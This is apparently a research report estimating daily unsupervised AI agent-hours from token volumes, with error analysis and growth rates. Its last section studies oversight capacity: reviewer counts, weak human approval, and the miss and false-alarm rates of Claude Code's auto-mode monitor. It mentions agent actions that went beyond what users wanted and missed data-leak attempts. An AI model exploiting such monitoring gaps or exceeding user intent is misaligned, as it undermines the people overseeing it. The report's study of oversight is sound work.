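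The dollar figures also suggest that OpenAI's agents use tokens quickly. In August, the top tenth of researchers each used at least $7,000 of tokens a day and the next 40% at least $600, so the average was at least $940 per researcher a day, or $38 per agent-hour. The same calculation for October, when the 90th percentile was $23,000, gives at least $3,260 a day, or about $71 per agent-hour. At an assumed blended price of $2 per million tokens, these minimums equal 19 million and 36 million tokens per agent-hour. Dividing a laboratory's internal tokens by the working value of 10 million per agent-hour would therefore probably overstate its hours.

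Most of these hours must be unsupervised. If a person can follow only one agent at a time, researchers who did nothing else all day could have watched at most 32% (1 ÷ 3.1) of the agents' hours in August. That leaves at least 68% unsupervised, and the October figure raises the minimum to 82%. OpenAI did find that people intervened at least once in more than half of successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But an agent can get one correction and then work alone for the rest of the task.

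OpenAI's ratio can't be applied to the rest of the world. Its staff can use AI without limits, and Johnston and colleagues describe the company as unrepresentative of typical organizations. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens generated by OpenAI's employees, compared with 63.3% for other organizations and 16.5% for individuals. Only 17.3% of users in those organizations, and fewer than 1% of individual users, had used Codex in the previous four weeks. If each of Codex's 5 million weekly users had run 24.8 agent-hours a day, the total would have been 124 million agent-hours daily. At 10 million tokens per agent-hour, that is 1,240 trillion tokens a day, more than Exponential View's estimate for all AI use worldwide.

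### Open-weight models on private and rented machines

Anyone with suitable hardware can self-host an open-weight model, which means running agents on it without buying tokens or sending requests to a provider. If the user rents the hardware, the payment appears in a cloud company's revenue, but the accounts don't distinguish it from a payment for training or ordinary computing.

Chip ownership shows who could run such agents. Five leading developers used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, which leaves 10 million for everyone and everything else. If 1% of those 10 million ran agents on Kimi K2.6 at the calculated maximum of about 55,000 tokens per second each, including cached input, they would process 475 trillion tokens a day, nearly as many as China reported for June 2026. If only 0.1% ran agents, at a tenth of the maximum speed, the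 total would be under 5 trillion. Both cases are consistent with the ownership data.

Some self-hosted agents don't use data-center chips. Some open-weight models run on workstation graphics cards, as in the TerraBench tests, and smaller ones can run on a good laptop. These machines are slow, but an agent left running on one all night adds more agent-hours than a much faster agent that finishes in ten minutes.

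Download counts are also a poor guide to hours of agent work. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, while an automated testing system may download the same files several times a day and barely use them. Downloads can show which models attract interest, and a sudden rise may be an early sign that people are moving to self-hosting. Converting downloads to hours would require knowing how many copies are running, on what hardware and for how much of the day.

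China's official total of 500 trillion tokens a day sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for self-hosted agents, even though the best open-weight models are Chinese. The total counts "token calls", which suggests that it comes from companies offering AI services, and it is unclear whether it includes models that businesses run on their own servers. It presumably leaves out Chinese models running abroad. When an American company self-hosts one, the tokens don't add to the developer's revenue either. The part of the total that comes from open-weight models can't be separated from the rest.

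### Companies that serve themselves

Meta is the best-documented case of heavy AI use inside a large company, because an employee built a leaderboard that ranked coworkers by the tokens they used. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days in the spring of 2026. At 10 million tokens per agent-hour, give or take a factor of 3, that is 2 to 18 million agent-hours, with a central estimate of about 6 million. The central estimate is equivalent to an average of about 8,400 agents running at once, or 2.4 agent-hours a day for each of the company's 85,000 employees. This assumes that agents used nearly all the tokens.

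These tokens may not be missing from the public record. The leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", was named after Claude, and Anthropic's revenue already includes any Claude tokens that Meta bought. If Meta's employees had used Meta's own models, the same work would not have appeared in any company's sales. Other companies that both develop models and own data centers, such as Google and ByteDance, can use agents internally on a large scale without buying any tokens.

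Published estimates based on the Meta figure vary mainly because analysts make different assumptions about caching. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* valued the tokens at about $900 million at Anthropic's API prices, or $15 per million, halfway between the input and output prices for Claude Opus. At a blended price of $1 per million, which is more typical of agents, they would cost $60 million. Epoch AI calculated that each employee used around 1 million output tokens a day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. At the ratio of 294 that Zhu and colleagues measured, the figure would be about 80,000.

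Some of the use was also wasteful. Munis reports that some employees ran agents for hours to raise their token counts. Engineers told The Pragmatic Engineer that many colleagues ran an internal agent that used enormous numbers of tokens for little or no result. The total would therefore be a poor measure of useful work, but the agents were still running, probably with nobody watching, so their hours count in full as unsupervised agent-hours. The conversion from tokens to hours may be off, though, because someone trying to maximize token use has a reason to choose very long contexts, which raise the number of tokens used per hour. The top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would take 39 agents running day and night at 10 million tokens an hour each, but only 13 at 30 million.

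Meta used 2 trillion tokens a day, between 0.2% and 0.5% of Exponential View's estimates for the whole world. Ten companies using that much on their own models would add only 2–5% to a world total that left them out. Self-hosting by thousands of smaller companies could be a larger omission, but there is much less evidence about it. Meta's use may also have grown considerably since the spring, but the leaderboard can no longer show this because the employee took it down two days after the press reported on it.

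### Traces in code and on the web

Agents also leave traces outside the companies that run them. Coding agents submit pull requests (proposed changes to a software project), and anyone can inspect the ones in public repositories. Some agents label their work, for example by adding a line that names the agent as a co-author. Counting these labels gives a minimum number of changes that agents helped write. The count misses changes whose authors removed the label, all private repositories, and the large part of agents' code that developers throw away.

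The amount of code can also reveal unlabeled agent work. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each accepted pull request by 41 core contributors to Codex's public repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. No one can do that much in a day unaided, so agents almost certainly did much of it, unless the estimates are wrong or contributors submitted several days' work at once. The 24-hour test would miss a day on which an agent did ten hours' worth of work.

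Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time AI saved, because without AI engineers would have built less or built things differently. The estimates are an even weaker guide to agent-hours, since they measure the size of the result rather than how long an agent ran. Contributors to a coding agent's own repository also probably use agents more than most programmers do. Repeating the measurement every quarter with the same estimating method could still show whether agents' role is growing.

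Automated web traffic includes some agent work that doesn't show up in code, such as research, shopping and filling in forms. Website operators can count visits from software that identifies itself as an agent, but this gives only a minimum, because an agent that controls a person's own browser may look just like that person. Counting all automated visits would overcount agents, because it would include programs that collect pages for search engines or for training, as well as chatbots that look something up. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns in one week of June 2026 used at least one external tool, so tool use alone doesn't separate agents from chat.

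The number of pages agents visit per hour also varies widely. An agent comparing flight prices might open hundreds of pages in a few minutes, while one that spends a night testing software on its own machine might open none. If websites start blocking agents or giving them direct access to data, page visits could fall while agents' hours rise. Web traffic can therefore be used to track one kind of agent activity, but it can't be reliably converted into hours.

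### What companies could disclose

Companies could close some of these gaps by publishing figures they already collect. Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, argued for this in November 2026, after Anthropic's IPO filing came out without token figures or the amount of contracted computing capacity that was delivered or in use. They compare AI developers to oil and gas producers, which must report their output, average price and average production cost to American investors under common definitions. They argue that investors need similar figures, and a common definition of a token, to judge whether Anthropic's spending on computing will pay off.

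The comparison with oil is imperfect because a token from a small model may cost a hundredth as much as one from a large model, whereas a barrel of oil is worth about the same whoever pumps it. A common definition of a token would correct for differences in how companies divide text, but not for this difference in cost. Investors would need figures for each class of model, and those would reveal more to competitors.

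Companies are most likely to object that this information is a trade secret. Tokens by type, combined with revenue, would reveal the average price customers pay after discounts, and adding computing costs would reveal profit margins. Companies already guard less sensitive information. The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment of how fast the company's models are improving. Publishing only company-wide totals, a quarter late, would reduce the harm and still give researchers enough to estimate agent-hours.

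Privacy is a weaker objection, because totals over millions of users don't identify anyone. Johnston and colleagues classified Codex requests automatically, without reading the messages. A narrow breakdown could expose a very large customer, but a company could avoid that by combining categories.

Companies could also reasonably argue that the numbers would be misleading. Fortune (2026) describes Amazon employees who felt pressure to use as much AI as possible, although the company had told them that token use would not affect performance reviews. The article cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. If investors rewarded token volume, companies could raise it by making agents re-read more text. This would inflate total running time less, but companies could still inflate that by leaving idle agents running.

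For estimating unsupervised agent-hours, a few figures would help much more than the rest:

| Figure | What it would replace | Current uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens by type (input, cached and output) | Guesses about caching and blended prices | Up to 19-fold between counts with and without cached tokens |
| Agentic share of tokens | The range of 23–77% | Factor of about 2 |
| Total running time of agents | Tokens per agent-hour | Factor of about 3 |
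| Running time by approval mode | Part of the guesswork about supervision | Factor of about 1.5 |

Total running time would be the most valuable, because it would make the first two figures unnecessary for any company that published it. Session length would be a poor substitute, since agents can spend most of a session waiting for their users. OpenAI has already published how long agents run for its researchers relative to the researchers' working time, and could presumably do the same for Codex customers. Approval mode would help less, because someone who has turned on automatic approval may still be watching the agent. None of these figures would cover self-hosted models, whose developers don't know how much people use them.

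No existing rule appears to require any of the four. US securities rules require companies to file contracts on which their business substantially depends, and regulators can ask a company that is going public for more information. Strauss and O'Reilly think that these powers could largely fill the gaps in public information about Anthropic's cloud partners, but that reporting on tokens needs new standards. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This reporting rule can cover the laboratories' own agents, but the summaries need not include how many hours those agents run. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used for training, but not how much agents run.

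In September, OpenAI argued that governments should require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Such a rule would cover part of the missing information. EconoTimes reports that the company called for such indicators again in November but gave no date for its next update.

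## A worked estimate, its error and its growth

With the values from the earlier sections, the core formula gives an illustrative estimate for autumn 2026:

> 1 quadrillion tokens a day × 40% agentic ÷ 10 million tokens per agent-hour = 40 million agent-hours a day
>
> 40 million agent-hours × 60% unsupervised = 24 million unsupervised agent-hours a day

Dividing by 24 gives an average of about 1.7 million agents running at once, 1 million of them unsupervised. The true numbers could easily be several times higher or lower.

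### The four inputs

Exponential View estimates a world total of one quadrillion tokens a day for mid-2026. That estimate may need two corrections that partly cancel. One concerns China, which has two reported counts for June. A chart in 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) shows that officials monitored a core volume of 175 trillion tokens a day, while a calculation that covered more of the industry reached 500 trillion. The smaller figure comes from a research institute under China's industry ministry, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026). If Exponential View used the larger count, replacing it with the smaller one would lower the world total to 675 trillion.

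The other correction is for growth since the middle of the year. Google's API traffic rose about 45% between its July and October reports. If the world total grew at the same rate, it had reached between 980 trillion and 1,450 trillion a day by October, depending on which Chinese count is right.

OpenRouter's traffic suggests a somewhat higher total. 新智元's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026) reports an estimate by Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, that its 28 trillion tokens a week were about 1% of the world's. That implies 400 trillion a day worldwide, close to Exponential View's lower figure of 440 trillion. OpenRouter was processing twice as much by July, so Clark's weekly figure probably dates from around May. In October it processed 790 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion a day, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October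 Token Volume* (2026). If OpenRouter's share was still 1%, the world total was 2.5 quadrillion a day. If it was 2%, the share Borri and colleagues give, the total was 1.3 quadrillion. An error factor of 2 puts the world total between 500 trillion and 2 quadrillion a day, which excludes the 2.5 quadrillion figure.

The agentic share of 40% is the middle of a range from 23% to 77%. The top figure is OpenRouter's share in September, measured by tool calls. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) instead scores each API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, on seven signals, such as how often the software calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys that score at least 0.5 out of 1 count as agentic, and those below 0.25 count as human. Agentic keys used 76% of tokens in October and 79% in November. Sorting keys could have given a very different result from sorting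 individual responses, so the agreement makes OpenRouter's share more credible.

The agreement doesn't make China's total any more certain, and China is the main reason for the wide range. 观察者网 reports that making one 90-second episode of an AI-generated drama takes 5 to 10 million tokens. An agent would take up to an hour to use that many, and China's total may include many such videos.

New evidence on tokens per agent-hour fits the working value of 10 million fairly well. OpenRouter's agentic requests averaged 86,200 tokens in October. At the 128 steps an hour that Zhu and colleagues recorded, that comes to 11 million tokens per agent-hour. The median gap between requests from an agentic key was 8.5 seconds. That rate would give 424 requests and 37 million tokens an hour, which is too high for a single agent because one key can serve several agents at once and the median barely reflects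 long waits.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes teams of Claude agents that reanalyze finance papers. In a sample of runs, the median paper took 126 million tokens, including cached ones. The agents with specialized roles worked for a median of 7.05 hours per paper, which gives about 18 million tokens an hour. This rate is also an upper limit, because the token count covers all agents, while the hours exclude the dozens that ran check scripts.

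The least certain input is the unsupervised share of 60%. OpenRouter's data can't improve it, since a person may be closely supervising the software behind an agentic key. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the 26% of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude led in August as done with only high-level human supervision. That seems to favor a value below 60%, and one as low as 25% is possible, although the 26% figure doesn't measure hours.

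### How the errors combine

The usual way to combine errors in a product is to assume that each input has a lognormal error. This means that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the estimate. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so the logarithm of an input's error factor is 1.645 times its standard deviation. Multiplying inputs adds their logarithms, and when errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up. The error factor *F* of the result therefore follows from those of the four inputs:

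> (ln *F*)² = (ln *F*₁)² + (ln *F*₂)² + (ln *F*₃)² + (ln *F*₄)²

| Input | Value | Error factor | (ln *F*)² | Share of the combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per agent-hour | 10 million | 3 | 1.21 | 52% |
| Total tokens a day | 1 quadrillion | 2 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Agentic share | 40% | 2 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Unsupervised share | 60% | 1.5 | 0.16 | 7% |

The squares add up to 2.33, and the square root of that, 1.53, corresponds to an error factor of about 4.6. The 90% range for unsupervised agent-hours is therefore 5 million to 110 million a day, or about 220,000 to 4.6 million unsupervised agents at any moment. For all agent-hours, supervised or not, the error factor is 4.4 and the range is 9 million to 174 million a day.

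Multiplying the four error factors together would give a combined factor of 18 and a range of 1.3 million to 430 million. The result could be that far off only if several inputs were very wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the chance that the true value lies outside this wider range is about 1 in 500.

The lognormal assumption wrongly allows shares above 100%, but with these error factors the chance of that is about 2% for each share, so it has little effect on the range. The distribution also has a long upper tail, so its average is about 37 million unsupervised agent-hours, about 50% above the central estimate of 24 million.

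Uncertainty in tokens per agent-hour contributes more than half of the combined error. If companies published the total running time of their agents, so that this input was known exactly, the error factor would fall from 4.6 to 2.9. A perfect count of the world's tokens would lower it only to 3.9, and a perfect measure of supervision only to 4.4.

Supervision's low rank as a source of uncertainty depends on an error factor with little evidence behind it. A more skeptical analyst might put the unsupervised share at 25% with an error factor of 3, and widen the factor for tokens per agent-hour to 4. The central estimate would then fall to 10 million unsupervised agent-hours a day, and a combined error factor of about 7.6 would give a range of 1.3 to 76 million. Tokens per agent-hour would still contribute the most uncertainty, at 47%, but supervision would rise to second place, at 30%. The two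 ranges overlap from 5 to 76 million, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears from the central estimates alone.

The closest earlier estimate, Epoch AI's for OpenAI's digital workers, has a much wider range. Its 90% range corresponds to an error factor of about 27, largely because its two ways of converting tokens into human work gave very different answers. Epoch AI used a mixture of both, which keeps the range wide when the methods disagree. Averaging them as if they were noisy measurements of the same thing would have produced a narrower range than the evidence justified. The two Chinese counts raise a similar problem, because one may have the right scope for this purpose and the other the wrong one, so a figure halfway between them might match neither.

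### When the errors are linked

The formula assumes that an error in one input says nothing about the errors in the others. If two errors are correlated, the sum of squares gains another term:

> 2 × correlation × ln *F*₁ × ln *F*₂

The term is positive when the two errors tend to push the result in the same direction, and negative when they tend to offset each other.

Some of the errors push the estimate in the same direction. For example, if there are more background agents that do a little work every few minutes than expected, the average agent uses fewer tokens per hour, so the same number of tokens represents more agent hours. The unsupervised share is also higher, because few people watch such agents. With a correlation of 0.5 between these two errors, the combined error factor rises from 4.6 to 5.3.

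Long contexts have the opposite effect. If agents re-read more text than expected, they use more tokens per hour, which lowers the estimate of agent-hours, but they also account for a larger share of the world's tokens, which raises it. If these offsetting errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error factor falls to 3.5. With both correlations included, it is 4.1, close to its value without them. These correlations are guesses, but they show that moderate links between the inputs matter less than the error in tokens per agent-hour.

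A mismatch in what the inputs count could cause a much larger error. 观察者网 reports that a coding agent running all day uses up to 7 million tokens. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 0.9 million an hour, the same as the rate in Zhu and colleagues' logs when cached tokens are left out. The Chinese figure may therefore exclude cached tokens, and China's national total might exclude them too. If it does, and half of the 400 trillion agentic tokens a day are Chinese, those 200 trillion tokens would represent 222 million agent-hours at 0.9 million tokens an hour. The other half would still represent 20 million, so the world total would be six times the estimate and well above the top of the 90% range. No published source establishes whether the Chinese total includes cached tokens, and the range doesn't allow for the possibility that it excludes them.

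AI laboratories' own agents are a smaller problem. Epoch AI estimated that the leading laboratories had around 10,000 employees in 2025. If each ran 46 agent-hours a day, the average for OpenAI's researchers in October 2026, that would add 460,000 agent-hours a day, about 1% of the world estimate. Even the Navier–Stokes run added at most 240,000 a day while it lasted. Agents used in training, and those that companies run on their own hardware, could add much more, but nobody has counted them.

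### Checks against chips, revenue and programmers

The estimate is well within the limit set by chip supply. The newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could process about 40 quadrillion tokens a day on a model the size of Kimi K2.6, with long contexts and most of the input cached. One quadrillion is 2.5% of that. If the model needed ten times as much computing power per token, the limit would be 4 quadrillion, still twice the top of the range for total tokens.

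If the published counts had come to 10 quadrillion a day, the chips could not have processed them with the larger model. That would have meant that the counts included some tokens twice, the typical model was smaller than assumed, or the chip estimate was too low, but the check couldn't have shown which. The check also tests only the token total, so it can't detect an error in the agentic or unsupervised share.

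The AA-AgentPerf benchmark provides a way to check the estimate without using tokens per agent-hour. In its results, one GB300 chip served 57.5 active agents. The estimated 1.7 million agents would therefore need about 29,000 such chips, or 2% of those sold by the end of 2025, and the top of the range would need about 8%. The benchmark's agents may do lighter work than real ones, but the chips sold would still be enough if real agents needed several times as much computing power. Because one chip can serve many agents, estimates of how many agents the hardware could run are high, but they don't measure how many are running. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that AI reached expert level at today's running costs.

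Revenue is a stricter test of the estimate of 400 trillion agentic tokens a day, because somebody has to pay for most of them. If half of Anthropic's usage revenue in the third quarter came from agents at $1 per million tokens, those agents used about 74 trillion tokens a day. That leaves 326 trillion a day for everyone else. At the same price, those would cost $119 billion a year, nearly twice Anthropic's total revenue at its third-quarter rate. But tokens used through agentic keys on OpenRouter cost an average of only $0.12 per million in the week of November 9, and at that price the 326 trillion would cost $14 billion a year. An agent-hour of 10 million tokens costs $10 at $1 per million and $1.20 at $0.12. The estimate is therefore plausible if most agents outside Anthropic run on cheap models, as they do on OpenRouter and probably in China.

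The same test makes both ends of the range less likely. If total tokens and the agentic share were both at the bottom of their ranges, agents would use 100 trillion tokens a day, and Anthropic's customers alone would account for three-quarters of them. If both were at the top, agents would use 1,600 trillion a day. Even at OpenRouter's low price, the tokens not sold by Anthropic would cost $67 billion a year, about as much as all of Anthropic's sales. Such a high total would probably require many tokens that nobody pays for, such as those used in free products or internally by companies.

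The number of programmers gives a third comparison. Epoch AI puts the number of software engineers at about 30 million and cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI daily. If those 14 million people used as many tokens as the average Meta employee did in the spring of 2026, they would use about 330 trillion a day, not far below the estimate of 400 trillion for all agents. Meta's employees were unusually heavy users, but use has grown since the spring, and many people who aren't programmers now run agents.

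Some engineers at Apple can reportedly spend much more, up to $300 a day. At $1 per million tokens, that would buy 30 agent-hours. If all 14 million daily users spent that much, they would run more than 400 million agent-hours a day, over twice the top of the range. The $300 is a spending limit rather than typical use, but it shows how much more programmers could use if their employers paid for it.

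### Why growth is hard to measure too

Growth can be easier to measure than the level itself. If a count always misses half of the tokens, it might show 50 trillion one year and 500 trillion the next, when the true figures are 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The tenfold growth is still correct. This works only if the count misses the same share each year, and counts of AI tokens often don't.

China's figures show how a change in scope can distort growth estimates. The narrower June count is 25% higher than March's 140 trillion tokens a day, which would mean 2.4-fold growth over a year if that rate continued. Using the broader June count instead gives growth of more than 160-fold a year. Much of the apparent surge in the spring therefore probably came from the change in scope.

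Even the narrower count may not be consistent. National usage grew about 28-fold a year between early 2024 and March 2026, and a sudden slowdown to 2.4-fold growth would be surprising while use of agents was spreading. The broader count's rise from December 2025 to June 2026, as reported by 金融界, works out to a little under 16-fold a year. That comparison is better because both figures come from the same institute, but half a year is a short period to extrapolate from.

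Growth estimates are less reliable when they compare figures from different sources. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) explains that the world's token use is difficult to estimate because companies disclose selectively and define tokens differently. It gives a range of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day for mid-2025. Comparing that range with the estimate of one quadrillion a day for mid-2026 implies growth of between 10-fold and 100-fold. The bottom of the range can't be right, because the same paper notes that Google's models alone were processing 980 trillion tokens a month, or 32 trillion a day.

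A third kind of drift occurs as agents use longer contexts and re-read more cached text, so that each token represents less of an agent's time. A provider that counts cached tokens will then report faster growth than one that doesn't, even if both serve the same number of agents.

### Why published growth rates differ

| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip capacity, for a fixed model and context length | Trend to early 2026 | 3.4-fold |
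| Google, model APIs | July to October 2026, annualized | 4.5-fold |
| Google, all products | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7-fold |
| World, Exponential View | Year to spring 2026 | About 10-fold |
| China, broad count | December 2025 to June 2026, annualized | Almost 16-fold |
| OpenRouter, all tokens | September 2025 to September 2026 | 23-fold |
| OpenRouter, agentic tokens | September 2025 to September 2026 | About 200-fold |

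Google's API series is the steadiest. It rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to Rijo's quarterly figures. Annualizing a single quarter's growth magnifies small errors. The rounded figures for the last two quarters give quarterly growth of 45%, or 4.5-fold a year, but Google reported 40%, which is 3.8-fold a year.

Epoch AI uses growth of around tenfold for both Google's total and Exponential View's world total, but Google's published figures for May 2025 and May 2026 show only 6.7-fold growth. Epoch AI also cautions that nobody knows how much of the growth came from small models, which are much cheaper to run.

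OpenRouter grew much faster, partly because it gained market share. Its traffic grew about 35-fold in the year from October 2025, while traffic on Google's APIs grew 4.6-fold. This raised OpenRouter's token volume from 7% of Google's to 55%. OpenRouter also started small, and in late 2025 a16z put its volume at just over 1 trillion tokens a day, compared with 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API.

A few cheap models account for much of the recent rise. 宋 (2026), in *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*, reports that one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion of OpenRouter's 252 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. Tencent's Hy4 flash, released only on November 16, processed another 26.6 trillion. Hy4 flash costs 0.02 yuan per million cached tokens, a fraction of a US cent. Such low prices may lead customers to run agents they wouldn't otherwise have paid for, or to let them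 re-read more text. The article treats OpenRouter's total as the world's, so a reader could mistake the growth of two models on one platform for a worldwide surge.

From early January to late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold while spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84%. The drop probably comes more from customers switching to cheaper models and from wider use of caching than from general price cuts. 金融界 reports that the average price of Chinese model services, adjusted to make models comparable, nearly doubled between late 2025 and 2026.

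Caching and longer contexts also raise token counts. 新智元 reports that cached text made up nearly 70% of the average agentic request on OpenRouter. An agentic request contained 11 times as many tokens as a human one in December 2025 and 24 times as many by October 2026. Some of the growth in agentic tokens therefore came from agents reading more at each step, rather than from more agents or agents running longer.

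The 200-fold rise in agentic tokens also came partly from agents' growing share of OpenRouter's tokens, which can't keep growing as fast. That share rose ninefold, from 8.5% to 76.8%, while total tokens grew 23-fold, and multiplying the two gives about 200. The share can grow by at most about another 30% before it reaches 100%. Even if total tokens grew 23-fold again, agentic tokens could grow only about 30-fold.

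Use can also grow faster than chip capacity for only a limited time. If use grows 10-fold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the fraction of capacity in use nearly triples every year. Starting from the 25% estimated for a large model, it would reach 100% in about 15 months. After that, use could keep growing at the same pace only if software became more efficient, agents ran on smaller models or companies moved chips from training to serving agents. Epoch AI expects prices for large models to rise if demand keeps outpacing capacity, which would slow the growth in use.

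### From token growth to growth in agent-hours

Since agent-hours are agentic tokens divided by tokens per agent-hour, their growth is

> growth in agent-hours = growth in tokens × change in agentic share ÷ change in tokens per agent-hour

About 7-fold a year is a reasonable middle value for worldwide token growth. It lies between the growth of Google's APIs and that of Exponential View's total, and an error factor of 2 gives a range of 3.5 to 14. Google, OpenAI's API and China together processed about 177 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. Sevenfold growth would bring that to about 1.2 quadrillion a day by late 2026, which is close to the worked estimate.

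Estimating how much the agentic share grew requires a guess about 2025. The agentic share on OpenRouter was 8.5% in September of that year, but many users of coding agents were connecting directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. If agents used 16% of the world's tokens then and 40% in autumn 2026, their share grew 2.5-fold. Growth would be 1.6-fold if the 2025 share was 25%, or 4-fold if it was 10%.

Tokens per agent-hour have probably risen as well. The rate in Zhu and colleagues' logs is more than five times that of METR's runs with models about two years old, which suggests growth of about 2.3-fold a year. Faster models contribute a little. 金融界 reports that Chinese models wrote an average of 78 tokens a second in August 2026, twice the 2025 average, and doubling the writing speed raises an agent's hourly use by about a quarter. But agents have also spread to lighter work with shorter contexts,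 and subagents keep each context small. Growth of 1.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.1 to 2.5, allows for both. The result is

> 7 × 2.5 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 10

so agent-hours grew about tenfold in the year to autumn 2026. The error factors of 2, 1.6 and 1.5 combine to about 2.5, which gives a range of 4-fold to 26-fold. The time it takes for agent-hours to double is then about three and a half months, and could be anything from two and a half to six. Unsupervised agent-hours probably grew somewhat faster, because automatic approval and scheduled agents became more common. If the unsupervised share rose from 45% to 60% during the year, they grew about 14-fold.

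The only direct measurement of hours points to faster growth. Agents' running time per researcher at OpenAI rose about 1.8-fold between mid-August and October 2026, which would be more than 30-fold a year if sustained. Agent use at most organizations probably grew more slowly, since few let their staff use AI as freely as OpenAI does.

Rapid growth also makes the estimate go out of date quickly. At tenfold growth a year, 40 million agent-hours a day in October would become about 71 million by January, a change almost as large as the error factor for total tokens. Longer projections are much less certain. After two years, the total would be 640 million agent-hours a day if growth were 4-fold a year, and 27 billion if it were 26-fold.

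## What the number says about the capacity to oversee agents

Agents run unsupervised for about 24 million hours a day according to the worked estimate, and the true figure is probably between 5 million and 110 million. Whether society can oversee that much work depends on how much of it people and automated monitors can check, how many problems they miss, and how fast they can stop an agent.

### How many reviewers it would take

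Take 10 million agent-hours a day, a round figure within the range. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the number of full-time reviewers needed is

> 10 million × 5 minutes ÷ 480 minutes in a working day ≈ 104,000

Agents also run at weekends, so reviewers with a five-day week would have to number about 146,000.

Five minutes is only enough for a skim. A person would need about two and a quarter hours to read everything a coding agent writes in an hour.

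Automated monitors reduce the work by choosing which cases people look at. If they flag one case per 100 agent-hours and each takes ten minutes to review, the calculation becomes

> 10 million ÷ 100 × 10 minutes ÷ 480 minutes ≈ 2,100

The table repeats these calculations for the central estimate and both ends of its range.

| Unsupervised agent-hours a day | Reviewers to read everything agents write | Reviewers at five minutes per agent-hour | Reviewers for flagged cases only |
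|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.4 million | 52,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 2.8 million | 104,000 | 2,100 |
| 24 million | 6.7 million | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| 110 million | 31 million | 1.1 million | 23,000 |

Requiring independent reviewers to look at every agent-hour would be impractical at either end of the range, so a better estimate wouldn't change the decision on such a rule. The range matters much more if reviewers look only at flagged cases, because one large company could hire 1,000 reviewers, but 23,000 would probably have to be spread over many employers. For 1,000 reviewers to be enough at the top of the range, monitors could flag no more than one case per 2,300 agent-hours.

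Review looks far easier if users check their own agents, except for the few people who run a large share of the hours. If the roughly 14 million developers who use AI every day shared the work equally, reviewing 10 million agent-hours would take each of them about four minutes a day, and reviewing 110 million would take about 40 minutes. But someone with 60 agent-hours a day, like the heaviest Codex users, would need five hours just to skim them.

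### How well people and monitors catch problems

Human approval is a weaker check on agents than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and constant requests lead people to stop paying close attention. The 93% alone doesn't prove inattention, because most actions are harmless and a careful user would also accept nearly all of them. A better test would be how often users accept actions they should refuse, but Anthropic doesn't report this.

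Agents can also ask for human input themselves. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This makes good use of human attention, but only when the agent recognizes that it is unsure.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow each action, except for harmless ones such as reading files. The second model first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then looks more carefully at whatever it would block. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the unwanted ones. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. That 17% is only nine actions, so the true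 miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%.

Small error rates produce large numbers when there are many actions. At the 128 steps an hour that Zhu and colleagues recorded, with one action per step, 10 million agent-hours contain 1.28 billion actions. Suppose that one in 10,000 is harmful. Then

> false alarms = harmless actions × false-alarm rate
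>
> missed cases = harmful actions × miss rate

| Per day | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 109 million | 5.1 million |
| Harmful actions caught | 120,000 | 106,000 |
| Harmful actions missed | 8,400 | 22,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.1% | 2% |

Spending ten minutes on each of the 5.1 million false alarms would take 107,000 reviewers, slightly more than it would take to spend five minutes reviewing every agent-hour. It would take fewer reviewers if most actions never reached the second model, but a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is clearly too high for a system that sends every alarm to a person.

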